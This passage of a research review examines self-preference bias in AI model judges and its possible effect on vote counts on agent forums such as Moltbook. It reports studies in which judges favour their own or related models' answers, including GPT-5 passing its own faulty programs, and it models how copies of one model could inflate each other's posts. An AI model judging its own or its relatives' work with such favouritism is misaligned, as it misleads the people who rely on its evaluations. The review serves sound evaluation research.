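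This shows that researchers can change the preference from inside the model. It doesn't show that recognition caused the preference, because Barzdukas and colleagues built the vectors from biased and unbiased verdicts, not from correct and incorrect claims of authorship. They cite earlier work by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who used steering to control whether a Llama 3 model recognised text as its own. A better test would be to apply a vector that controls recognition while a judge compares two unchanged texts. If the judge stopped recognising its own text but still preferred it, recognition could not be the main cause. If the preference disappeared, the researchers would need to check that the vector had not also changed which qualities the judge favours in a text.

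### What each explanation can still account for

The claim that models cannot recognise their own writing is no longer a good general objection to the recognition view, at least for the newest models and long texts. Chae and colleagues' experiment also supports the view, because judges rated an unchanged selection higher when told it was their own. The step with the least evidence is whether a model forms a belief about authorship when it reads a post for another purpose. Even if it does, it would probably believe "Claude wrote this" and not "I wrote this", and Perrault and Wilder found that models do not always favour an instance merely because it shares their weights.

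Tastes that all models share cannot explain why swapping in two synonyms affected the judgement of an answer's author more than that of other judges, or why GPT-5 was so lenient towards its own programs. A model's own tastes could explain the synonym result, and its own blind spots could explain much of the programming result. These causes affect a vote count in much the same way as recognition does, but they need different remedies. Disguising a post's style would do little if copies upvote it because they hold the same mistaken belief.

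We can learn almost nothing about deference from the rewriting experiments, because the judges saw no labels or vote counts. Deference is also harder to separate from recognition now that models can identify which company's model wrote a text. Hiding authors' names was meant to remove the influence of group labels, but if an agent can infer from the prose that Claude wrote a post, it can still favour the post because it favours Claude agents as a group. Repeating Panickssery and colleagues' false-label test with models as good at identifying style as Opus 5.5 would show whether they follow the label or the prose when the two point to different authors.

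## Does the preference survive when quality is held equal?

A model that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a weaker one gets 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the strong model is right on 36 questions, and only the weaker one on 6. The strong model then judges those 42 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. If it judged perfectly, it would pick its own answer 36 times, or 86 per cent of the time, so even a heavy preference for its own answers would be warranted.

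Now suppose the judge picks its own answer 39 times, including 3 of the 6 times that answer was wrong. Those 3 picks could be favouritism, or the judge may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it got those questions wrong itself. Choosing at random would also pick about 3 of the 6. One way to check is to replace its 6 wrong answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge picks 3 of those as well, it does not favour its own. If it picks only 1, it gave its own answers 2 extra votes, and only those 2 are unwarranted.

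If copies of a model preferred their own writing on a forum because it was better, this would not inflate votes, since unrelated readers would prefer it too. Researchers have used answer keys, outside judges, pairs of equally good answers and statistical adjustment to separate this preference from bias.

### Wrong answers from someone else

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions). According to the summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, it found that strong judges' self-preference was mostly warranted. The unwarranted cases are those where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.

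Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these cases exaggerate the bias, because a model that cannot answer a question is often unsure how to judge the answers. They therefore built a null model, which estimates how often a judge would make such mistakes if it had no special liking for its own text. It works as in the example above:

1. Find a question where the judge's answer is wrong and a rival's is right.
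2. Record the probability that the judge picks its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and record the probability that the judge picks that one.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

An average near zero means the judge is as likely to accept other models' mistakes as its own. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, the researchers used answers that outside judges had rated worse than the rival's.

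They applied this test to four earlier studies, including Panickssery and colleagues' summaries and the reading test from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Across 16 models and nine datasets, 51 per cent of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured.

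On the reading test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5 per cent, 7.6 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own, by 6.5 points. Much of the preference for wrong answers on this test may be confusion rather than the favouritism it had seemed to show. Confusion could also help explain why swapping two synonyms affected the verdicts of the model that wrote the answer more than those of outside judges. That model had got the question wrong, while some of the outside judges had probably got it right, which would make their verdicts harder to change.

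More of the preference remained on AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests. After the correction, three Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no preference for their own inferior answers, but the 7-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion versions favoured theirs by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Within the Qwen family, at least, a more capable model isn't necessarily a fairer judge. Of the judges tested on both collections, Gemma 2 9B had the largest remaining preference, at 22.9 points.

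The correction may remove too much when the substitute answer comes from a model related to the judge, because it then also removes any preference the judge has for writing from its own model family. That preference would matter on a forum where several versions of Claude take part.

### Judging against a known fact

Self-preference is hardest to find when the judge only has to check a fact. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. A model wrote a text under instructions such as avoiding commas or including a certain word. A program confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit would fix it without breaking another. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its own recent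 writing. A model from another family judged the same edit outside that conversation.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 per cent of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 per cent. The difference of −5.1 points (95 per cent interval −12.9 to 2.7) is no evidence that models defended their own drafts. When models rejected edits to their own drafts, they nearly always objected to a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme in a limerick. They expressed a plain preference for the original in only one of 39 rejections.

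The study tested four mid-tier models, and Guey and Bougault caution that a sample of this size could miss effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison models also differed greatly in strictness. Those that judged Llama's drafts rejected 43.6 per cent of the edits, while those that judged GPT-4o mini's rejected 8.8 per cent. It is therefore hard to tell from an individual model's results how it treats its own work.

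Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of verdicts in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and had AI systems review the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each review caught the errors. For eight reviewing systems that each ran on one company's models, the researchers compared the verdicts of that company's judge with those of the other two judges.

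The judges showed no sign of favouring reviewers from their own company. The judge from the same company as the reviewer credited 1.37 percentage points fewer catches on astrophysics papers and 0.17 points fewer on machine-learning papers. The second figure is indistinguishable from zero, and even the first is too small to suggest a bias against those reviewers. When only one of the three judges credited a review with a catch, that judge was from the reviewer's company in 17 per cent of astrophysics cases and 24 per cent of machine-learning cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

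The judges in this audit had a description of each planted error, so they only had to look for it in the review. They did not rate how persuasive or well written the review was. Because the test compares the three judges with one another, it could not detect a preference that all three share.

### The same answer, different judges

Medical questions leave a judge much more room to apply its own standards. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models each answer an existing collection of 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The researchers showed the answers in random order without names, and instructed the judges in the prompt not to guess who had written them.

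The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

*bias* = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2. Quality alone doesn't create a bias, because the outside judges can rank a good answer highly too.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without the scoring criteria in the prompt. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when judges ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient.

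A simple count of wins would have given a different result because it doesn't account for the quality of the answers. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30 per cent of its competitors, but it still had a bias of 0.73 places because the outside judges ranked its answers even lower. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its competitors and had a bias of 0.97 places. Its bias could not have been much more than one place, because the outside judges already placed its answers about second on average.

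Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 questions, labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so most of it must come from the answers themselves. Chae and colleagues found that the words "your own selection" raised ratings. The results could differ because a model may not treat a product name as "your own", and because a true label adds little if the judge already responds to the text. If Ansari and colleagues' result carries over to a forum, hiding authors' names would do little to reduce this kind of preference.

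The fixed-answer measure does not show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might rate its own answers highly because it gives weight to clinical details that the other models overlook. A comparison with doctors could test this, but the study's physician review is not complete. The measure also does not show whether a judge recognises its own writing or just has preferences that no other model shares. Judges ranked answers by their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it does not show whether the preference extends to the company's other model.

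### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach compares only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models respond to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every response from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around a dirty showerhead.

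Each model then compared its own responses with others of equal quality, and the researchers counted a preference only if the model chose its own response in both orders. They subtracted a baseline from this share to get a score. The baseline was how often the model chose a designated response in both orders when neither response was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, for a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 per cent, against 42.2 per cent, for a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured others', and three scored close to zero.

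A score near zero does not always mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but its verdicts nearly always changed with the order of the responses. It firmly chose its own response in only 0.7 per cent of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7 per cent.

The baseline may also fail to cancel out general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although the researchers intended it to. In the baseline pairs, each response serves in turn as the designated one, so a taste for long answers raises the count in one case and lowers it in the other. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will therefore choose its own responses more often than the baseline, even if it would like an equally long response from any other model just as much. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could mean that it prefers a style it doesn't usually write in. Comparing different judges on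 the same pairs, as in the medical study, would help to separate these possibilities.

"Equal" is also a rough category. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, which is more than twice the permitted gap. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers chose difficult cases for this check.

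### Support for relatives

Statistical adjustment can correct for quality without an answer key. *Who Judges Matters* gives the clearest example of why this correction matters. Judges from four model families compared answers from all four, but never answers they had written themselves. A simple measure of bias is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others. Across the four families, this measure almost perfectly tracked the quality of each family's answers (correlation 0.95). It made Qwen's judge, whose family wrote the best answers, look strongly biased (16 points), and Yi's judge, whose family wrote the worst, look fair (−0.4 points).

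The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Qwen and Yi each favour related models by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by about 3.4, for an average of 6.7. This preference persisted when the researchers used human verdicts to adjust for quality. Those verdicts were noisy, though, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

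Familiarity seems to explain much of the preference for relatives' answers. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of a relative's answer as to a token of another family's answer. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61 per cent. They caution that this association does not prove that familiar wording causes the preference. The preference may also be larger than measured. In 55 per cent of comparisons, the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted these as ties, which hides any preference in them.

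After using third-party judges to adjust for answer quality, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) also found a bias towards answers from a judge's own model family. Roytburg and colleagues object that this adjustment does not distinguish warranted from unwarranted preference, so the practical effect of the bias remains unclear.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence, using human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The researchers compared how often a judge favoured answers from its own or a related model with how often people and other judges favoured the same answers. In nine of 12 pairings of judge and model, the judge favoured them by 5.2 to 11 points more.

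Preference was not always stronger between more closely related models. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7, while GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's by 11. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table below sets out the main results. Their units differ, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Judges | How it controls for quality | Result |
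|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* | Strong models | Correct answers | Most self-preference is warranted |
| Roytburg and colleagues | 16 models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Another model's wrong or inferior answer | 51% of earlier results remain significant |
| Guey and Bougault | Four mid-tier models | A program verifies each edit | −5.1 points (−12.9 to 2.7) |
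| Zubeldia and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | Same review and same planted error | −1.37 and −0.17 points |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight models from four companies | Outside judges rank the same answer | +1.22 places out of a possible 7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 models | Outside models score both answers about equally | Eight positive, nine negative, three near zero |
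| *Who Judges Matters* | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi 1.5 | Judges from other families assess the same answers | +3.4 to +8.4 points for relatives |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 12 models | Human preferences and other judges | +5.2 to +11 points in nine of 12 pairings |

The task explains part of the disagreement. Judges showed favouritism when they ranked medical answers on overall merit, but not when they looked for a planted error or checked an edit against an instruction. Mikhailov and colleagues found a similar pattern when the same judges compared the same answers on different criteria. The average preference was 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for sounding natural and 1.7 for safety.

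However, favouritism can persist even when an answer key exists. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 often passed its own faulty programs even though a software test could prove them wrong. It had to judge the code by reading it, which is much harder than finding a description of a known error. Favouritism may depend on how easily the judge itself can establish the answer.

The bias also varies widely between models. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias was nine times that of Qwen 3.8 27B. Results are mixed for Claude, the model that Moltbook's agents most often named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score of Yang and colleagues' 20 models, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than outside judges did. The versions, tasks and measures all differ, so this isn't evidence that newer versions favour themselves more. But because models vary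 so much, an average across them is a poor guide to a forum where one model predominates.

Whether a model appears to favour its own answers can depend on whether it scores or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than outside judges did, yet ranked the same answers 2.22 places higher. It may score every answer strictly and still rank its own highest. Rankings are more useful for a forum because a judge's general strictness does not affect them.

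But rankings can make a small preference look large. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so their answers were often close in quality, and a slight preference could move one answer up several places. An agent that upvotes only posts it finds clearly good might treat all five the same.

These results suggest that models have a modest preference for their own writing on open-ended tasks, and often for that of related models. Some models show no such preference, so the results don't justify treating every judge as biased towards itself.

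### Doctrines have no answer key

None of these studies measured preference for posts about doctrines or community norms. The closest is *CAREBench* (2026), which tested whether models respond acceptably to prompts that pose risks to children. Its judges applied a norm, but one they were given in advance. After adjusting 7,489 verdicts for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, the researchers found signs that judges favoured responses from their own model family. The effect did not appear to change the overall comparison between models much.

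Mikhailov and colleagues found a small effect for safety, but people rated the two answers equally safe 94.6 per cent of the time, so most pairs contained nothing to disagree about. The result is therefore weak evidence that moral judgments leave less room for favouritism. A dispute over whether agents should treat memory as sacred would involve a real difference between the answers.

Judges also agree less when they have no list of known errors to check against. In Zubeldia and colleagues' audit, verdicts on planted errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 between judges. A second panel, which had no such list, decided whether other criticisms of the papers were valid, and its correlations were 0.32 to 0.58. The lower agreement could reflect each model's own biases or random variation. The researchers did not test this second panel for favouritism.

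Researchers cannot check whether a preference for a tenet such as "memory is sacred" is justified, as they can with a mathematics answer. Using outside models to decide which doctrine is better would make those models' preferences the standard. Researchers could still keep the text fixed and change the judge, as the medical study did. Comparing copies' votes on a post with unrelated models' votes would measure inflation directly, without anyone having to decide whether the doctrine is true.

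## How far a small preference can move vote counts

The preferences measured so far are often only a few percentage points, but a forum adds up many votes and ranks posts by the totals. A simple model can illustrate how much a small preference could matter there, though nobody has measured the model's inputs on a live forum.

### A thousand voters

Suppose 1,000 agents read two equally good posts, one written by model A and the other by model B. Of these voters, 800 run on A and 200 on B. Each upvotes any model-written post with probability 0.50, plus a premium *g* if its own model wrote the post. The expected votes are:

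A post: 800(0.50 + *g*) + 200(0.50) = 500 + 800*g*

B post: 800(0.50) + 200(0.50 + *g*) = 500 + 200*g*

The gap is 600*g* votes. Both posts are inflated in the sense defined earlier, but the A post gains 800*g* votes and the other gains 200*g* because the A post has more copies among its readers.

The gap that self-preference creates between an A post and a B post depends on how unequal the two groups of voters are. With 600 A voters and 400 B voters, the A post would gain 600*g* votes and the B post 400*g*, a gap of 200*g*. With 500 of each, both posts would gain 500*g* votes and the gap would be zero. Self-preference therefore helps one model's posts overtake another's only if one model has more voters.

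The 80 per cent share has a rough basis in introduction posts on Moltbook. Lin and colleagues searched these posts for model names and matched about 1,290 agents to a model family, 1,014 of them to Claude. Another 2,359 agents mentioned only OpenClaw, and 6,696 gave no clue to their model. The Claude agents also ran several versions of Claude, so they were not all copies of one model.

For *g*, I use 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15, which give gaps of 12, 30 and 90 votes. These values are close to the combined, film and question-answering premiums reported in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Across the combined premium's 95 per cent interval, the gap ranges from 5 votes in B's favour to 28 in A's. The value of 0.15 is high because the question-answering premium is on a different scale. Converted to the scale of the other two, it is about 0.07, which gives a gap of 44 votes.

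### How ranking magnifies the gap

With *g* = 0.05, the expected count is 540 votes for the A post and 510 for the B post. A visitor who saw both totals might consider the posts about equally popular, but a ranking by votes puts the A post first whether it leads by 1 vote or 100.

How often the A post leads depends on how large the expected gap is compared with the variation due to chance. A voter who upvotes with a probability near 0.50 adds about 0.25 to the variance of a post's total, so 1,000 voters add about 250 if their votes are independent. The difference between two posts then has a variance of about 500, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 22 votes. The expected gap of 30 votes is 1.34 standard deviations. If the difference approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the A post leads about 91 per cent of the time.

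Real posts also differ in quality. Suppose these differences shift each post's expected total with a standard deviation of 50 votes. Each post then adds 50² = 2,500 to the variance of the difference between the two totals, raising it to about 5,500, which is a standard deviation of 74 votes. The 30-vote gap is now only 0.40 standard deviations, so the A post leads about 66 per cent of the time.

| Premium *g* | Expected votes, A post | Expected votes, B post | Gap | A ranks higher, equal posts | A ranks higher, quality varies |
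|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 516 | 504 | 12 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 540 | 510 | 30 | 91% | 66% |
| 0.15 | 620 | 530 | 90 | over 99.9% | 89% |

For the converted premium of 0.07, the last two figures would be about 98 and 73 per cent. Adding voters would reduce the effect of chance but would hardly change the last column. If the differences in quality grew in proportion to the number of voters, the three figures would level off at about 57, 66 and 90 per cent.

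A higher rank can bring more readers. In the simulated social network of *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 70 per cent of the agents' engagement went to the first three posts in the feed. The top post received as much engagement whether or not it was news. According to the study, the size of this effect should not be relied on, because a language model takes in the whole feed as one input, while a person scrolls through it.

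Suppose the higher-ranked of our two posts gets three-quarters of the later readers. With *g* = 0.05 and equally good posts, the A post gets 51 per cent of the pair's votes but, on average, about 70 per cent of those readers. If quality varies, it gets about 58 per cent of them on average.

Ranking does not always magnify an advantage, though. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a forum of 20 to 40 agents with personas taken from Moltbook. They used five open models from different companies and rotated which model ran each persona. The agents posted and commented but did not vote. Comments raised a post's rank, and the researchers added random variation so that each agent saw a different feed.

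Posts by one model, gpt-oss-20b, attracted extra comments from all five models. In the usual set-up, Qwen agents commented on them 19 per cent more than random mixing would predict. The figure rose to 35 per cent when feeds were nearly random and fell to −3 per cent when every agent saw the same ranking. Perhaps the agents then commented on whatever was at the top, whoever had written it. In the usual set-up, the lead of gpt-oss shrank over time, as the extra comments from other models fell by roughly half between the first and last quarters of the runs.

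The effect of extra votes also depends on the ranking formula, which in this simulation adds the logarithm of a post's score to a bonus for being recent. Going from 510 votes to 540 raises a post as much as posting it 20 seconds later, while going from one vote to two raises it as much as posting it four minutes later. A large lead in votes may therefore do little for a post's rank on such a site, even though a single early vote could raise it a lot.

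### Posts with few votes

Suppose only ten agents vote, eight running on model A and two on model B. With *g* = 0.05, the expected count is 5.4 votes for the A post and 5.1 for the B post. The gap is 0.3 votes, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.2. The A post leads about 46 per cent of the time, the B post leads 36 per cent, and they tie in the remaining 18 per cent. If a coin toss settles ties, the A post ranks higher about 55 per cent of the time. That figure is 52 per cent with *g* = 0.02 and 66 per cent with *g* = 0.15.

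The gap grows in proportion to the number of voters, but chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. With *g* = 0.05 and equal posts, it takes about 250 voters for the A post to rank higher three times out of four.

Even with a large audience, a small preference has little effect on which post ranks higher if few agents vote. Suppose 1,000 agents read each post but upvote only 1 per cent of the time, or 1.1 per cent for their own model's posts, which is the same 10 per cent relative increase as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. On average, the A post would get 10.8 votes and the B post 10.2, so the A post would again rank higher only about 55 per cent of the time.

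Most Moltbook posts fall in or below this range. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a mean of 2.4 upvotes per post and a median of zero. A small preference would seldom change which of two typical posts ranks higher, but it could matter for the few that attract hundreds of votes.

### From forced choices to upvotes

The premiums come from forced choices, which even a slight preference could decide. If an agent on a forum instead upvotes every post it considers worth reading, a slight preference won't change its votes on two posts that both easily qualify. So the true *g* for upvotes could be much smaller than the values in the table, though it could be larger for models or subjects that nobody has tested.

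Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation provides a rough check in a setting closer to a forum. Applying the earlier shortcut for the own-model premium to their tables of which models commented on which gives a premium of about 8 per cent of the comments expected from random mixing when two models shared the forum, and 11 per cent when three did. The middle row of the table uses a *g* of 0.05, which is a 10 per cent increase on a base of 0.50, so it is at least plausible. But this is weak support, because results varied widely between runs and a comment can be a criticism.

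### Votes that are not independent

The 91 per cent figure also assumes that voters react to each post independently, but a post that pleases one copy is likely to please many. The version with varying quality allows for a little of this. Its standard deviation of 50 votes corresponds to a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents' votes on a post.

Model judges can be far more alike than that, even when they are not copies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine verdicts carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges comparing pairs of answers provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared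 errors.

If votes in the example had a correlation of 0.39, the difference between two posts would have a standard deviation of about 440 votes. The A post would then rank higher only 51, 53 or 58 per cent of the time for the three premiums. The 0.39 figure is only a stand-in, because it comes from errors on questions with known answers, not from upvotes. But if copies react to posts in much the same way, votes will usually depend far more on whether a post suits them than on who wrote it. The premium would have a small effect that is noticeable over hundreds of posts but rarely decides the result for any one of them.

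This calculation assumes that votes are correlated because agents react similarly to the post. Agents can also react to earlier votes, as in the herding experiments, so a small early lead might grow. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes on Moltbook are related to the size of a post's discussion and the author's standing. Either could make votes depend on one another, even when the agents run on different models.

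### Adding a shared taste

Now suppose all 1,000 voters like model-written prose, whichever model wrote it, and this raises their chance of upvoting either post by 0.10. With *g* = 0.05, the expected count is 640 votes for the A post and 610 for the B post. Both have gained 100 votes, so the gap between them is still 30. A human-written post without this advantage would fall further behind both.

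The gap does change if the voters prefer one model's prose. If B's style raises every voter's chance of upvoting by 0.03, B's post gains 30 votes, which cancels A's advantage from self-preference. Differences in appeal between models can be large. In Roytburg and Ippolito's runs with two or three models, agents on gpt-oss received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments on average. Longer posts explained part of this, but gpt-oss kept a lead after the researchers adjusted for length.

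A shared taste for model-written posts can also limit the premium that voters give their own model. If voters already upvote 98 per cent of model-written posts, favouring their own model's posts can raise the upvote rate for those posts by at most 2 percentage points.

### When every reader upvotes

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which vote counts had no room to move. Its simulations tested whether language models reproduce the results of classic social experiments, including one on how a comment's starting score affects later votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on people in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely.

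In the simulation, 12 agents took turns reading a comment about extending library hours during exams. Each saw the current score and could upvote, downvote or abstain. The comment started with a score of 0, +1 or −1. All 12 agents upvoted it in every condition, so the final scores were 12, 13 and 11. The model had correctly predicted that the starting score would influence people, but it did not influence the model's agents. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have made them inclined to approve.

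The result held up in repeated runs, but not in all eight models tested. On average, a starting upvote had no effect in 3.8 of every 5 runs. In the rest, it led to more upvotes about as often as it led to fewer. The comment was a mild proposal that few readers would oppose, so a divisive doctrine might not be treated the same way.

If agents on a forum upvoted everything they read, both posts in the example would get 1,000 votes whatever the value of *g*, so self-preference could not change their order. The votes would not show which post the agents preferred. If the posts had different numbers of readers, each post's total would equal its number of readers, and self-preference could matter only by influencing which posts agents opened.

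A visitor would still see 1,000 upvotes and no downvotes, which looks like overwhelming consensus. The absence of downvotes is poor evidence of agreement on Moltbook too, where 99.1 per cent of posts have none, including many that nobody upvoted.

### More votes and more believers

Extra votes do not by themselves make an idea more widely held. With *g* = 0.05, copies and their premium add 40 votes to the A post, but those votes come from agents that have already read it. These agents may have upvoted the post because they preferred its prose, or because they were instructed to vote, without adopting the idea.

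To gain adopters, the A post has to reach new readers. Suppose 1,000 more agents each read one of the two posts, and the higher-ranked one again gets three-quarters of them. Without a premium, the A post would get 500 of these readers on average. With *g* = 0.05 and posts of equal quality, it would get about 700, and if one reader in fifty adopts the idea, the extra 200 readers would produce four more adopters. If quality varies, the A post would gain about 80 extra readers and fewer than two more adopters. The adoption rate is invented, but at any low rate the post would gain far fewer adopters than readers.

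Even agents that adopt the same word may not share a belief. Lin and colleagues tracked which words appeared in similar contexts to "crustafarian" on Moltbook. In the first week they measured, these included "gospel" and "temple". Five weeks later, they included "taoism" and "moltatholic", and "crustafarian" had become less common. Agents that used it in the first week may have meant something quite different from those that used it five weeks later, but a count of its users would group them all as followers of one religion.

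## What the records of agent platforms show

The word "crustafarian" is the best-documented case of an idea spreading on Moltbook. Lin and colleagues counted more than 521 agents that used it, in over 80 of the forum's communities. Agents could hardly have coined it independently, as they might a sentence about memory, so most probably picked it up from another agent's post, the church's website or their owners. The count is therefore good evidence of spread, but weaker evidence of belief, because an agent that mocks the religion also uses its name. The 521 agents were only about 0.3 per cent of the 171,700 registered at the time. Lin and colleagues do not report which models these agents ran on, so the group could be mostly copies of Claude or a cross-section of the forum.

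### Words that spread without settling

Lin and colleagues tested whether words on Moltbook settle into shared meanings. They represented each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. They recalculated the numbers for each of Moltbook's first eight weeks and compared the results with eight weeks of Reddit and 171 months of PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board.

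| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit | PTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in a word's use from one period to the next | 0.226 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| Overlap between a word's 25 closest neighbours in successive periods | 0.268 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Correlation between the size of one change and the next | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.622 |

The words used alongside a given word changed about twice as fast on Moltbook as on the human forums. The last row covers the 200 words that changed most on each forum. On Reddit and PTT, the size of one change helped predict the size of the next. On Moltbook, the correlation between successive changes was much the same when the weeks were put in random order, so the researchers found no sign that earlier usage constrained later usage.

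Lin and colleagues suggest that agents cannot build up shared meanings because nothing on the forum alters their weights. Moltbook was also very new, so they checked whether its age could explain the result by analysing the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a young Reddit community. Its correlation was 0.082, lower than Moltbook's, although it differed significantly from the result for randomly ordered weeks. This is weak evidence against the age explanation. Lin and colleagues also assume that agents remember nothing beyond a conversation, but OpenClaw agents can keep notes in files.

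The result suggests that a shared prior is not enough to fix what a new word means. If it were, copies should have used "crustafarian" in much the same way from week to week.

Planting an invented term is a cleaner test of adoption, because nobody on the forum has used it before. In February 2026, the website Failure First published nine posts containing the invented phrase "decorative constraints" in six Moltbook communities. Over two weeks, the posts received no upvotes and 20 comments, 18 of them automated spam. At most one commenter took up the phrase. The test was very small, but it helps balance the case of "crustafarian", which researchers chose to study because it had spread.

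### Do votes and replies change what agents post?

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether agents influence one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*) concluded that agents ignore both votes and the agents they interact with. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *MoltNet*) concluded that agents respond strongly to votes and converge on local norms.

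To test the effect of votes, Li and colleagues took blocks of ten consecutive posts by one agent. In each block they picked out the 30 per cent with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30 per cent with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones in content and away from the unpopular ones:

*net progress* = (change in distance from the unpopular posts) − (change in distance from the popular posts)

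If an agent's next ten posts are 0.05 further from the unpopular posts and 0.03 closer to the popular ones, its net progress is 0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08. Net progress centred on zero across all agents, and the values looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts. Another test compared agents' posts before and after they commented on someone else's post. The agents' later posts moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day.

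These tests are well controlled, but they could miss the kind of influence that matters for a doctrine. They average the content of many posts, so an agent that praised the Church of Molt in one of its next ten posts would barely change the result. Agents also had little feedback to respond to. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 per cent of Moltbook posts receive no upvotes, so an agent's "popular" and "unpopular" posts may differ by only a vote or two. Only an agent with at least 20 posts can fill two blocks, and the average author in the data had written seven or eight.

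Feng and colleagues instead calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its highest-voted post. The share was about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35 per cent for those with karma of around 5. The researchers read a share above half as a sign that votes encourage posting.

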